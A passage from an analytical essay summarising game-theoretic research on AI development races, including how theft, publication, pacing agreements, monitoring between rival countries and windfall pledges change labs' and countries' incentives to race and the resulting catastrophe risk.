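2. Relative to what the lab expects to have, that is a gain of 0.075 × 3p(1 − p)/(3p + 1).
3. Getting the payoff a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent.
4. Multiplying the sum by the number of labs gives the hurdle. If each lab adds its own danger, the multiplier stays at 3 when a fourth lab joins.

| | Leader's hurdle, percent a month | Other labs' hurdles |
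|---|---|---|
| One lab a year ahead of two | 7.0 | 7.8 and 7.8 |
| One laggard catches up | 8.0 | 8.0 and 7.0 |
| A fourth lab joins, level with the laggards; total danger unchanged | 10.5 | 9.7 each |
| A fourth lab joins, level with the laggards; each lab adds its own danger | 7.9 | 7.3 each |

These are incentives at fixed positions, not a new equilibrium. As in the earlier result for three contestants, one laggard's catch-up makes the other laggard compete less. Whether entry or catch-up has the larger effect depends on how danger adds up across labs. The last row is more realistic if each lab can cause a disaster with its own systems. In that case, catch-up raises the existing labs' incentive to race slightly more than entry does, but entry also adds another lab that could cause a disaster.

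### When labs publish everything

Gan also finds a case in which labs with equal access to one another's work barely race. If every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps it win the prize. Each lab's research also advances everyone's frontier, so each lab has a reason to weigh the whole danger against its own gain from finishing sooner.

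Labs then slow to the pace they would choose together. In the three-lab example, they cut research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent, the race lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. Removing the competition for the prize but keeping the labs' work separate would cut research only to 0.33 percent. The labs would have no reason to slow down if nobody learned anything about safety during the delay.

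Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal:

- A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does.
- Any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

Theft is further from the ideal than any ordinary release, because work passes only from the leader to the thief. The leader should cut back its effort, as in the earlier leakage model. But the thief can still get ahead by combining the leader's results with its own private research, so it still has a reason to race, which full publication would remove.

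### Whether rivals can slow down together

A close race may be faster but also easier to stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms, one of which may start ahead of the other. Each firm can change its development speed at any time, and racing means developing at full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it.

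In one equilibrium, both firms always race. In another, called *pacing*, the follower develops at full speed while the leader slows down or pauses until the follower has caught up. Both then advance only as fast as safety research does. If the leader is already too far ahead of safety research, it keeps racing. Under pacing, joint restraint can begin only once the follower has caught up, so a theft could make it start sooner.

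Pacing is an equilibrium only if there is enough danger to make racing unattractive. Suppose a unit of progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that the disaster rate is constant while progress is ahead of safety. If that rate is below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing isn't.

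Pacing is harder when rivals see a model only once its developer releases it, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. With a discount rate of 3 and a disaster rate of 0.75, the paper's formulas imply that pacing works only if the delay before release is at most 0.27 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.9, the limit is 0.61. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator. Their model assumes that both firms face the same delay, so it doesn't cover the case where only one side can see the other's progress, for example through a spy inside the leader's systems.

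In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about narrow capability gaps. Two countries of unequal capability choose between racing, which means continuing to advance, and a joint pause, during which either could secretly advance. The leader can safely pause only if it would have time to detect and respond to a secret advance before its rival caught up.

In Gan's illustrative example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge, which fades as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement is possible in the example only if the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. A theft that makes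 the follower's own research much more productive could therefore rule out an agreement that was possible before.

The two papers differ mainly in what rivals can see. Pacing works between evenly matched firms when each quickly notices the other speeding up, while in Gan's model countries have to pay for monitoring that may miss a secret advance. Because theft is often secret, it probably makes an agreement harder even where it removes the gap.

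### How long a stolen advantage lasts

A follower that depends on diffusion doesn't stay level for long after a one-time theft. In the simplest version of Gan's model, both sides' own research runs at a constant speed, and diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month. If the leader keeps moving, the gap settles at

(leader's speed − follower's own speed) / 0.106

If a theft completely closed a gap that had settled at this level, half of the gap would return in about six and a half months. At the same level and date, the follower in Gan's model can advance on its own at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace.

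A theft that doubled the follower's own speed, from 13 to 26 percent of the leader's, would shrink the long-run gap by only 15 percent, while one that doubled the rate of diffusion would halve it. For this kind of follower, continuing access to the leader's work matters more than better methods, and a single theft of finished work intensifies the race only briefly. These figures depend heavily on Gan's estimate of diffusion, which is based on assumptions about the follower's lag and catch-up time rather than direct measurement.

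### What a lead is worth if a rival can steal it

So far we have assumed that the prize keeps its value after a theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that winning may be worth less than supporters of racing believe, partly because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. Theft could also make winning worth less, because being first brings only a short advantage if the loser can copy the winner's technology soon afterwards.

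In the lottery contest, suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, but with probability q the loser steals the winner's technology afterwards and the two end up equally well off. The expected difference between winning and losing is then 1 − q, so total spending falls by a fraction q.

The expectation of another theft can lower total spending by more than catching up raises it. If a theft cuts a laggard's unit cost from 2 to 1 but also convinces both sides that the chance of a later theft is above 11 percent, total spending falls. For a laggard whose unit cost started at 4, the threshold is 36 percent.

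An agreement to share the winnings has a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to donate part of the winner's profits to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The pledge works like lower enmity because a team loses less when a rival wins. Suppose the lead is 0.3, enmity is 1, and the winner gives half its profits to causes that the teams consider half as bad as a disaster. Enmity effectively falls to two thirds, and the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.45. But if a theft has reduced the lead to zero, safety stays at zero unless the winner pledges everything.

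The risk of theft can also remove a country's reason to race when its rival does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a table in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the other country does. If the risk of theft reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3, a country that expected its rival to hold back should hold back too. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, unless theft also made losing much less harmful.

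A leader might instead respond to the threat of theft by hurrying to use its advantage while it lasts. A country that expects AGI to bring lasting military dominance may see a short lead as its only chance to secure that dominance. The threat of theft weakens the incentive to race only if the leader believes a temporary advantage isn't worth winning.
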